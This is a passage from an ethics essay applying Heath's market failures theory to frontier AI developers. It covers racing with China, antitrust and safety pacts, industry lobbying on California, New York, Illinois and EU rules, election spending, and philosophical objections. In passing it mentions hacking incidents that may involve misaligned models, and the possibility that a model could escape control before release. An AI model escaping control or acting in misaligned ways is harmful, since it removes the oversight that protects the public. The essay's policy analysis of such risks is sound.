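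Heath's defence of competition does not extend to rivalry between the two governments. He justifies competition by the benefits that markets bring to the public, but countries that compete for military power do not sell anything to the people they threaten, and no theorem shows that their rivalry leads to an efficient result. Whether the United States should accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe to stay ahead of China is therefore a question for the ethics of war and national defence, not for a theory of markets.

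National defence could justify something that Heath's theory forbids, just as a wartime government may order a factory to run without its usual precautions. But that decision belongs to a government that answers to its citizens, and even that government has no authority over people in other countries. A company that makes the decision itself while selling subscriptions has a much weaker justification. It may have an excuse if officials press it to move faster, but less of one if it lobbied for that pressure.

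The facts also limit the defence. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and a six-month lead leaves room for a six-week delay. For most leading American companies, the rival close enough to overtake them during such a delay is another American company. A developer that neglects security to save time may also lose its model to foreign spies, so fear of China is a reason for some of the work Anthropic is doing in its six weeks.

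The defence is stronger against a delay of several years. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He favours pausing AI research to buy time and show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training. It relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Nobody knows whether China would accept a deal, but a company that cites China's ambitions to justify its speed should at least support trying to reach one.

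### Safety pacts and antitrust law

AI companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to run the same tests or to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors whether or not it did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. An agreement to delay better products limits what customers can buy, so it could fail under either approach.

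An agreement to limit competition may be illegal even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because a court may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Under Heath's theory, the society's argument would at least deserve consideration, since clients often cannot judge whether a design is safe. But the ban would probably still be wrong, because inspectors could check the designs without stopping engineers from competing on price.

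AI companies have already been sued over a supposed slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the suit. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to each company slowing down on its own. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of one.

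Amodei had asked the government to mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson gives his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations. He thinks they are asking for protection from new competitors.

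The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not prevent customers from suing.

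Companies can do much joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the dispute suggests. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, for example, restrains trade much less than agreeing on a release date. Governments can also bring rivals together. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A law that required every developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

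Heath's theory judges agreements between competitors by their effects on others as well as on the competitors, so it can permit a safety pact even though it condemns price-fixing. Sprinters who agree to run slowly cheat the spectators, but an agreement not to take steroids makes the sport better. In the two-company game, an agreement raises the companies' combined profits from $4 billion to $6 billion in either industry. The airlines' agreement to keep fares up costs passengers $8 billion, while the AI companies' agreement to run their tests spares outsiders an expected cost of $20 billion.

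Since the companies gain the same $2 billion either way, Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious. The theory could permit a pact only if the pact covered the dangerous practice and left prices alone, outsiders could check that it reduced the risk, and new companies could join on the same terms.

Even a sincere pact could do more harm than good. In the worked example, a month's delay for testing is well justified if the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the release adds only 0.001 points, the harm from the delay far exceeds the benefit, and customers would be right to complain that the companies had agreed to keep a better product from them.

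## Lobbying against AI risk rules

A law that made every developer run the same tests would get them out of their dilemma without an illegal pact. Whether legislators pass one depends partly on the developers' lobbyists and on the executives and investors who help pay for election campaigns. In 2007 Heath added a fifth imperative for this situation to the four he took from sport: firms should not oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure.

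### Leaded petrol and seat belts

Heath's examples are the oil companies that fought the ban on leaded petrol and the American car makers that lobbied against compulsory seat belts, safety glass, catalytic converters and fuel economy standards. He calls this "doubly unethical", because the firms first profited from a market failure and then spent heavily to keep it in place. Some did so even when the rule would have made little difference to their profits.

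Leaded petrol is a clearer example of market failure than the lack of seat belts. Lead from exhaust pipes got into the blood of children whose parents had never bought the petrol, so the ban corrected an externality. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, and a driver who wants one can pay for it. The lack of seat belts was a market failure only if buyers underestimated the danger, perhaps because car makers kept quiet about it.

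Lobbying can do far more damage than the conduct it protects. Suppose twenty dye works each save $100,000 a year by dumping waste that costs a local fishery $300,000. If all twenty pay for a campaign that defeats a law requiring them to treat the waste, they save $2 million a year and the fisheries lose $6 million.

The law would also have removed the best excuse for dumping. A works that treats its waste when the others don't may lose customers to cheaper rivals, but a law that binds all twenty raises everyone's costs. A manager who says he would treat the waste if his rivals did the same should therefore welcome the law. Heath cites the economist William Baumol, who argued in *Business Responsibility and Economic Behavior* (1974) that firms that voluntarily take on social costs are at a competitive disadvantage. Baumol thought business would do more good by helping governments write rules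 that bind everybody.

Taken literally, Heath's imperative goes too far, because it concerns a rule's goal and not its effects. Suppose the treatment law required a method that cost each works $500,000 a year. The law would correct the externality, but the treatment would cost $200,000 more than the harm it prevented. The works would have a good reason to oppose the law, especially if they could point to the $100,000 method.

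### Whose failure is rent-seeking?

*Markets, Games, and Lobbying* defends Heath's comparison between business and games but takes a stricter view of lobbying than he does. It concludes that lobbying is an impermissible way to compete, though sometimes excusable, because it routinely produces market failures, often by design. A ban this broad would be hard to defend, because if the fishery is also a business, the ban would condemn its lobbyist for asking for the treatment law.

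Firms also lobby for favours. A sugar company might seek a tariff on foreign sugar, which would let it charge more without making better sugar. Economists call this rent-seeking, and Heath counts it among the ways of profiting from market failure. The philosopher Peter Jaworski agrees that it is usually wrong but objects to the term "market failure". He makes the objection briefly in *Moving Beyond Market Failure* and at length in *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens* (2013), where he argues that the word "market" should identify what caused the inefficiency. The legislature imposed the tariff, so he calls it a government failure, just as he would call it a "Zeusian failure" if Zeus had ruined the sugar crop with lightning.

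Whether a problem is called a market failure or a government failure affects where people look for a remedy. A market failure is a standard argument for government intervention, while a government failure suggests that the government itself needs reform.

Heath replied to the first of these papers in 2013. In the passage Jaworski quotes, Heath restates his main claim that firms should respect the spirit of the rules where the rules do not secure efficiency. On this view it hardly matters which institution failed, because the sugar company still profits in a way that makes the economy less efficient. Jaworski also explains that Heath uses the term differently because he classifies a failure by the kind of transaction that goes wrong, and a tariff distorts ordinary sales. Heath's answer seems enough for deciding what a firm may do, though Jaworski's label is more useful to someone trying to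 reform a legislature.

In practice they disagree less than the argument suggests, because Jaworski still holds firms responsible. He argues that an executive's duty to shareholders does not justify seeking every legal favour, since shareholders cannot authorise her to do what they may not do themselves. He accepts that legislators, whose job is to protect the public, carry most of the blame when they break its trust, but he thinks a company that presses them to do so carries some too. He proposes renaming the theory the "market and government failures approach", with a duty to avoid contributing to either kind of failure.

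Jaworski's definition of rent-seeking is also more neutral than the usual one, which includes wastefulness. He defines it as the pursuit of profit where political actors decide who gets the money, so some rent-seeking could benefit the public. But he warns that managers are poor judges of when it does, because they tend to believe whatever suits them and struggle to imagine what would happen without the political favour. He therefore recommends a general ban with exceptions.

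### Winning the game and changing its rules

*Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era* (Néron, 2015) is the fullest treatment of lobbying under Heath's theory. The title refers to the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision that corporations may spend money on advertisements for or against candidates. Néron thinks it is a mistake to infer, as many people do, that a firm may pursue its own interests in politics because it may do so in the market. He explains why with an example from the economist and theologian Daniel Finn.

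Firms may act selfishly in the market because competition there benefits the public, but that reason does not cover writing the market's rules. The same distinction applies in college ice hockey. If universities in the northern United States asked the college sports association to make every team practise outdoors on natural ice, they would be trying to regain the advantage they had before artificial rinks. Northern teams may train as hard as they like to beat southern teams, but that does not entitle them to make southern teams worse by rewriting the rules.

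The political economist Robert Reich concludes that companies should stay out of politics altogether. Néron does not go that far, because legislators need information that only the industry has. Under his version of the theory, firms may not use politics to create or prolong market failures, but they have a duty to supply expertise for rules that would correct those failures, and even to promote such rules. He also thinks most corporate speech on policy should meet the standards of truth that apply to advertising, which are higher than those for political speech.

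Heath and Néron both admit that this is far from how businesses behave, and Heath calls the implications almost utopian. Néron suggests that the theory is better suited to designing laws on lobbying than to guiding a manager's daily decisions. But a developer has weeks or months to decide whether to oppose a safety bill, and usually has policy staff to help.

### Five questions to ask about a developer's position

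The debate suggests a test that an outsider can apply to a company's public record:

1. Does the rule address a real market failure?
2. Does the company object to the rule's aim or to its design?
3. Does it offer a workable alternative that would reduce the same harm?
4. Does it argue honestly, using the estimates of risk and cost that it uses itself?
5. Would the rule, or the company's own version of it, protect established companies from new ones?

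The answers do not add up to a score. If a rule addresses no market failure, a company may oppose it as long as it does so honestly. If the rule does address one and the company objects to the aim, good manners and a detailed submission do not justify its opposition. Most real disputes are about a rule's design. The third question matters a lot in those cases, because a company that wants the harm reduced should be able to say how.

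A bill might require the $2 billion testing programme from the worked example before every major release. The programme is well worth its cost if a release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of disaster, but not if it adds only 0.001. A developer with good evidence for the lower figure can honestly oppose the bill. It could propose a cheap screening test for every model, with the full programme required only for those that fail.

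The same amendment would help with the fifth question. A company that earns $10 billion from a release can afford the programme, but a newcomer that expects to earn $1.5 billion cannot, even if its model is harmless. The established company might support the original bill because newcomers cannot afford the programme.

### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill addressed an externality, and its cost threshold exempted almost every start-up.

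Anthropic objected to the bill's design. In a July 2024 letter, it offered its support if the legislature removed a proposed new agency and stopped the state from penalising developers before any harm had happened. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. On 21 August, Dario Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. This is a good record on the second and third questions, because the company said what would change its position and then changed it after legislators amended the bill.

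Anthropic proposed a weaker alternative that relied more on deterrence, with developers liable for a catastrophe if their precautions had been inadequate. But the threat of damages is least effective at preventing the largest disasters. The amendments made the bill easier to accept partly by weakening its control over the catastrophic risk that justified it.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. A federal law would have been better, but Congress had none ready in 2024 and still had not passed one by December 2026, so the prospect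 of one did not reduce the risk.

Meta, which publishes open-weight models, argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing them, since developers cannot control what other people do with a model after its release. This was partly a fair criticism of the bill's design, and amendments partly addressed it by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But the same lack of control is also what makes a dangerous open model dangerous, so Meta's argument, if followed to its conclusion, is an objection to the bill's aim.

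Some of the campaign against the bill was dishonest. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator circulated a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate the misuse of their software. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury and applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state about their safety plans. Legislators removed the penalty in August.

Some AI developers opposed California's SB 1047, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that the state should probably pass it. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

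### The laws that passed

SB 53, which requires disclosure but sets no limit on risk, met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI's proposal was a concrete alternative aimed at the same danger, and the European code is in some respects more demanding than SB 53. But California would have had to depend on officials elsewhere for enforcement.

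New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Hochul for changes, and her amendments removed the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended act while calling for a federal standard.

It was reasonable to object to the ban's wording, because "unreasonable" is vague and a developer might not learn what it meant until a court decided. But a company that accepted the ban's aim could have proposed a definition, such as a list of capabilities that no model may have without certain safeguards. Deleting the ban instead left the law with no limit on the risk, which is the same result that an objection to its aim would have had.

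An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further in the developers' favour. It would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion of damage, provided they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had testified for the bill and that Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said it supported approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm without keeping the technology from people and businesses.

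The five questions are about opposing rules, but they also apply here. Today a careless developer in the worked example faces an expected liability of up to $1 billion. Under the bill it would owe nothing unless its carelessness amounted to recklessness. The publishing requirement gives the public some information in return, but SB 53 shows that a state can require publication without giving up liability. Under Heath's theory, asking legislators to widen a market failure is at least as bad as asking them not to correct one.

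### Lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe is harder to judge on honesty. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the most capable models should need a government licence. The following month *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The final Act did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

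OpenAI's public and private positions are compatible. GPT-3 was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a company can sensibly want strict rules for future models and light ones for its current product. But people who heard only the public testimony would have had a misleading idea of what OpenAI was asking for in private. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

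European developers lobbied as well. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to leave the most general models to codes of conduct. This suited the French developer Mistral, which had campaigned against binding rules for such models. The final Act kept binding duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

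Four months later the Commission itself proposed delaying a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of those rules until December 2027 and some until August 2028. The official reason was that companies would need technical standards that were not ready. This is a legitimate objection to the design of the rules, and outsiders can check it because it stops applying once the standards are published. A company that cites missing standards should be helping to write them. The request for a blanket two-year pause was harder to justify because it would also have covered duties that developers could already meet.

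### Overriding the states

In the United States, developers have focused much of their lobbying on replacing state laws with a single federal one. OpenAI proposed in March 2025 that the federal government exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

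President Trump then turned to the courts with an order in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws.

The companies' complaint about differing state laws is reasonable. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot build fifty versions of it, and every state that writes its own reporting form adds to the cost without necessarily making anyone safer. If a federal law reduced the risk as much as SB 53 and the RAISE Act together, a company could ethically support it and oppose further state laws.

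The ten-year moratorium was different because it came with no federal safeguards. A company that sincerely wants one good federal law instead of fifty state laws can ask Congress not to override the states until the federal law takes effect. If it supports the override now and promises to discuss a replacement later, its alternative fails the third question, however strongly it favours regulation in principle.

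Legislators also depend on developers for the facts. Anthropic's letter to Congress about the hacking incidents did not oppose a bill, but it blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration. The company later walked the letter back. A senator who believes the misconfiguration explanation will see less need for a rule about misaligned models. Néron's standard of commercial honesty would require the company to say what else might explain the incidents.

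### The 2026 elections

Lobbying is cheap by the standards of the industry. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, while Meta spent about $26 million on every subject it lobbies about. The sums for the 2026 elections were much larger:

| Group | Sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million, raised in 2025 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and others |
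| Meta's political committees | $65 million, reported by February 2026 | Meta |
| Public First Action | $20 million, given in February 2026 | Anthropic |

The sums cover different periods, and only part of the money had reached campaigns by those dates. Leading the Future wants a national framework in place of state laws. Meta's committees support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

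Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI did not contribute as a company. Such gifts are common, and Néron cites research finding that at least 83% of executives and directors at the 500 largest American companies have made political donations. Heath's 2023 version of the theory applies to everyone in the market, so its limits still bind an executive who spends his own money to protect his company's profits. But an executive is also a citizen with opinions about technology, and nobody can tell from the size of a donation whether he made it to protect those profits or to support his opinions.

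Election spending does badly on the honesty question because a group that wants to defeat a candidate will use whatever argument works. One of Leading the Future's main targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the US immigration authorities, although one of the group's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. Voters learned nothing from these advertisements about what was wrong with the RAISE Act, and other politicians may have concluded that sponsoring such a law would make them targets too.

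Anthropic's $20 million supports a cause in line with the fifth imperative, but the company cannot be sure that its money will pay for better arguments. Another objection comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Néron discusses. Dworkin thought that corporate wealth in politics undermines the equality of citizens. Matching the donation would take 400,000 people giving $50 each. On Dworkin's view, that is a problem even if Anthropic is right about AI. Heath's theory, which focuses on efficiency, barely addresses this problem, because an unequal political system can still pass efficient laws.

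### When supporting a rule is self-serving

Several critics see the developers' support for regulation as rent-seeking. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge in 2023, using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. Andreessen cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI start-ups and later helped fund Leading the Future, so he also had a financial interest in the argument.

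A rule with a fixed cost can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. But SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so it puts a considerable burden on Anthropic and little on newcomers. The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 poorly. However, legislators cannot fully protect newcomers and also cover every risk, because a small company with a clever method could build a dangerous model and escape most of the law.

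The charge fits other proposals better. A licensing system like the one Altman suggested in 2023 would let officials decide who may compete, and established companies would have the lawyers to satisfy them. The antitrust exemption that AI companies sought in 2026 raises the same suspicion. Anthropic's support for strict controls on chip exports to China is a mixed case, because the controls may slow a dangerous race but also hold back companies that compete with Anthropic on price.

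Heath's theory does not require firms to have good motives, so selfish motives do not settle any of these cases. If a treatment law cleans up the river, but one dye works supported it because it had already bought the equipment, the law is still justified if it would be worth having even when that dye works gained nothing from it. The bootleggers' support for the Sunday ban is no evidence that the ban was bad, but it is a reason to check who supplied the estimates of its benefits.

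A developer can make its support for AI risk rules more convincing by backing provisions that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Compulsory outside audits of unreleased models, for example, would fall mainly on the few companies that have powerful models they do not sell. The audits would hardly affect start-ups, and the companies paying for them would gain no customers.

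## Objections to the market failures approach

Under Heath's theory, a developer acts wrongly if it skips an inexpensive safety test, hides a danger or lobbies to keep its risk unpriced. A developer could admit to all three and still reject the theory. Critics argue that the theory fails in real markets, that it requires knowledge managers cannot have, that efficiency is too narrow a standard, and that it lets executives settle moral questions the public should decide.

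### When market failures offset each other

The first welfare theorem describes a market that meets every condition for efficiency. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if a market cannot meet one of these conditions, it will not generally do best by meeting all the others. Breaking a second condition may bring it closer to efficiency, because two failures can push in opposite directions and removing one may leave the other unchecked. A market that meets nine conditions out of ten is therefore not necessarily better than one that meets eight.

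Moriarty illustrates this with a government that subsidises gas, oil and coal, so that people use too much of them and too little solar power. Subsidising solar power as well might do more good than abolishing one of the three existing subsidies.

The theorem is a serious problem for Heath because he derives firms' duties from the conditions for efficiency. If obeying one of those duties can make a real market less efficient, the duty seems to lose its justification. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that no substantive ethical guidelines follow from Heath's approach.

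Heath concedes that once a country has one tariff, adding another might help. In his 2014 book he bases his argument on individual exchanges instead of the whole economy. A voluntary exchange makes both parties better off, and a firm is a custodian of resources that exist to satisfy people's needs, so it should not waste them. The conditions of perfect competition then serve as rules of thumb that managers must check against the facts of their own market. Moriarty replies that individual exchanges cannot support the rules, because customers of a price-fixing cartel also gain from what they buy, or they would not buy it. If Heath looks at the whole economy, he faces the second-best problem again.

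In 2019 Heath gave a simpler answer. He invoked the advice given to medical students to consider common illnesses before rare ones. Heath thinks a rare case has distracted Moriarty, since pollution and price-fixing are "almost always bad". Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, quotes this reply but finds it too confident. Bennett's counterexample is the oil cartel, whose high prices also held down pollution. Moriarty wants separate evidence for each rule.

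Heath's answer is reasonable for most markets but less helpful in a market where there is some reason to expect a rare case.

### Would cheaper AI be more dangerous?

Frontier AI may be a market in which one failure partly offsets another. Developers do not pay for the risk they impose, so AI is too cheap. But few companies can afford to build a leading model, and those that can may be able to charge more than it costs to serve a customer. Higher prices would mean fewer users and perhaps less misuse.

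Suppose a month's access to a model costs the developer $10 to provide and imposes an expected cost of *h* dollars on outsiders. The efficient price is 10 + *h* dollars. Competition would push the price down to $10, while developers with market power charge $20. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, because doubling the error doubles both the number of mistaken decisions to buy or not to buy and the average loss from each. The loss is proportional to *h*² at the competitive price and to (10 − *h*)² at the higher one, so the higher price does less damage whenever *h* is more than $5, half the developers' markup.

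| Monthly cost to outsiders | Efficient price | Error at $10 | Error at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $12 | $2 too low | $8 too high |
| $5 | $15 | $5 too low | $5 too high |
| $10 | $20 | $10 too low | None |
| $30 | $40 | $30 too low | $20 too low |

Heath asks firms to show restraint when they have market power. An executive who did so by cutting the price to $10 would do good in the first row and harm in the last two.

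However, most of the danger probably does not grow with each subscription. A terrorist needs only one account, and a model could escape control before anybody can buy it. The speed of development and the quality of testing matter more. Market power could help with these too, because a company without close rivals has more time to test. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race is also usually safer with fewer teams.

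But the hope of winning market power is also a reason to race, and in Tan's model a bigger prize makes players more willing to deploy a dangerous system. Companies can also spend the profits from high prices on larger training runs. It is therefore unclear whether having few developers makes AI safer, since the theorem shows only that such an offset is possible.

The second-best problem weakens the case for some of Heath's duties, such as cutting prices or making it easier for new developers to enter the market, but it barely affects the duty to run a cheap safety test. In the worked example, a $2 billion testing programme saves outsiders $50 billion. If the company raised its prices to pay for the tests, some customers would stop buying, but the resulting loss would have to reach $48 billion to cancel the net benefit.

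Moriarty could say that this calculation proves his point. If firms should do whatever makes the economy more efficient, Heath's duties only stand in for a calculation of consequences, and the theory is no longer distinctive. But the duties lose their justification if firms should follow them even when doing so makes things worse. Heath does have to give something up here, but the loss is small for catastrophic risk, because a developer that calculates the consequences honestly will usually find that it should run the test.

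### How much risk is the right amount?

In *What's the Point of Efficiency*, the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Louis Larue argue that Heath's theory requires either too much of managers or too little. They begin with a firm that dumps waste in a river. Some dumping may be efficient. Suppose the dye works can remove nine-tenths of its waste for $100,000 a year, but removing the rest would cost another $1 million and save the fishery only $30,000. The efficient choice is then to leave the last tenth in the river.

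To find the efficient level of pollution, the firm would have to know how much everyone downstream would pay for cleaner water. In a perfect market, it could learn this from prices. But people downstream have no market in which to sell permission to pollute, so a manager who tries to act as if the market were perfect needs information that only a perfect market could provide.

Developers face a harder version of this problem, since estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold. But a manager can often recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. The testing programme halves the added risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, so it pays for itself if

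½ × *p* × $100 trillion > $2 billion

where *p* is the probability the release adds. That is true whenever *p* is above 0.004%. A manager who cannot decide between 0.01% and 0.1% doesn't need to, because she should run the tests either way.

The objection is stronger when the decision is whether to release the model. If the public gained nothing from the release, the company's $10 billion in earnings would equal the cost to outsiders of a 0.01% risk. Any public benefit raises that threshold, and honest experts could disagree about whether a release's risk is above or below it. So applying the theory to some releases requires knowledge that nobody has, but applying it to most safeguards does not.

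Heath could make his approach less demanding. He suggests that when people will not comply with the best set of rules, we should turn to the next best, and so on. Endörfer and Larue object that he doesn't say which kinds of non-compliance justify a step down. After enough steps, firms could carry on as usual. This concession would suit AI companies, since each can say that its rivals will not comply with strict rules. To prevent this, Heath needs to keep his distinction between justification and excuse and not weaken the rules because firms break them.

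The objection that the theory asks too little concerns Heath's defence of individual exchanges. If a deal only has to benefit the people who make it, a monopolist can charge what it likes, because its customers still gain. Similarly, a chatbot subscription can benefit the customer and the developer while endangering everyone else. Endörfer and Larue acknowledge that Heath also forbids firms to exploit market failures, but they think he can no longer explain why, now that he has given up on reaching the efficient state.

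This argument works better against Heath's rule on monopolies than against his rule on externalities. The monopolist's customer agreed to the deal and gained from it, but a bystander did neither, so the benefit to buyer and seller gives her no reason to accept the risk.

Endörfer and Larue also argue that a perfect market can do terrible harm. In their example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, Bob sells them, and Ann loses her income and starves. No market has failed, so nobody has broken Heath's rules. Heath would have the state support Ann through taxes. They reply that Bob might then pay more in tax than he gained from the market, in which case not everyone wins. This objection could matter a great deal if AI put millions of people out of work in countries with weak welfare systems, but it matters less for catastrophic risk, which Heath's rules do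 cover.

### A ban on foreseeable serious harm

Endörfer and Larue would repair the theory by giving up the aim of perfect efficiency. In their version, firms may make any deal they believe benefits both sides, but they must not discriminate, for instance by race or sex, or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious, morally relevant harm to outsiders. Foreseeable harm includes harm the firm should have known about as well as harm it did know about.

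They defend these limits by asking what a firm could justify to each person affected. An externality is wrong because it makes outsiders worse off without their consent or compensation. Some are still tolerable. For example, workers might accept mild air pollution from a steel mill that gives them good jobs, whether or not the level of pollution is efficient.

In several respects this version suits frontier AI better than Heath's. A developer can concentrate on the worst dangers and worry less about small harms, without having to find the efficient amount of risk. It also remains responsible if it declines to run a test, because it should have known what the test would have shown. It would owe a justification to the farmer in Indonesia who bears the risk and gets nothing from the model, even if people elsewhere gain enough to make the release efficient.

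The difficulty is that "foreseeably" doesn't specify how likely a harm must be. In the worked example, there is a 99.9% chance that the release adds no disaster, so a ban covering only probable harm would permit it, while a ban covering any possible harm would also forbid driving. The ban needs a threshold between the two, and setting one requires the same disputed probabilities that made Heath's version hard to apply.

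Justifying the risk to each person separately is also harder than it looks. Before the release, each person faces a 1 in 800,000 chance of death, which is a weak complaint. If the disaster happens, each of the 10 million people killed has the strongest possible complaint. Endörfer and Larue mention a debate about whether consent matters before or after the event, but they leave it open for lack of space. The two answers will often agree about a steel mill's smoke, but whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is justified may depend on which answer is right.

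Their ban probably better describes what developers owe outsiders, but developers still need Heath's arithmetic to decide how much they should spend.

### Efficiency and justice

In *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, Cohen and Peterson (2019) accept that satisfying consumers' preferences is a moral good. But they classify this as a consequentialist argument, one that judges markets by their results, so other moral considerations can outweigh it. They think Heath's conception of business ethics is too narrow and encourages people to treat every social problem as an economic one.

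Heath can answer that he treats efficiency as only part of morality. He leaves fairness largely to the state, which can tax and redistribute. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics supports this division of labour. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if the government first redistributes what people own.

Singer (2016), in *Justice Failure*, replies that these ideal conditions do not hold either, and that real governments often fail to do their part. He compares firms to boxers, who can fight hard because a referee and a ringside doctor look after their safety. If someone has bribed the doctor, a boxer can no longer rely on the doctor for safety. Singer calls a state's failure to achieve a morally desirable form of equality a "justice failure". Such failures include governments too dependent on special interests,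 unequal protection of rights, and an indecent distribution of wealth. He thinks firms should not profit from them.

Singer developed these categories for liberal societies, but protection from the risks of frontier AI is also unequal between countries. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, while many poorer countries have no regulator that can do this to an American developer, although the same disaster would kill their people too. A developer that takes more risk because those people cannot stop it is profiting from a justice failure as well as a market failure.

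According to Bennett, the philosopher Charlie Blunden separates two versions of Singer's proposal. Heath can easily accept the first, which adds duties of justice that don't conflict with his rules. The second, which lets justice override efficiency, sacrifices more efficiency, and governments can often promote equality with a smaller loss. A baker who pays more than the market wage out of fairness may have to hire fewer people, while a government can top up low wages from taxes.

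For most AI safeguards, efficiency and fairness do not conflict, because the same test improves a release on both counts. They conflict when a release has large total benefits but all of them go to a billion people in rich countries. Heath would normally leave it to the state to compensate the other seven billion. But no state can tax the winners and pay the losers worldwide, and nobody can compensate the dead. Singer has the better argument here, because Heath's division of labour between firms and the state depends on a world government that does not exist.

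### Inefficient, or a violation of rights?

On the market failures approach, risking everyone's life is wrong mainly because it wastes resources, which sounds strange. A drunk driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children, and calling the driving "inefficient" seems to leave this out. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath deliberately avoids basing his rules on rights or fairness because people disagree so much about both.

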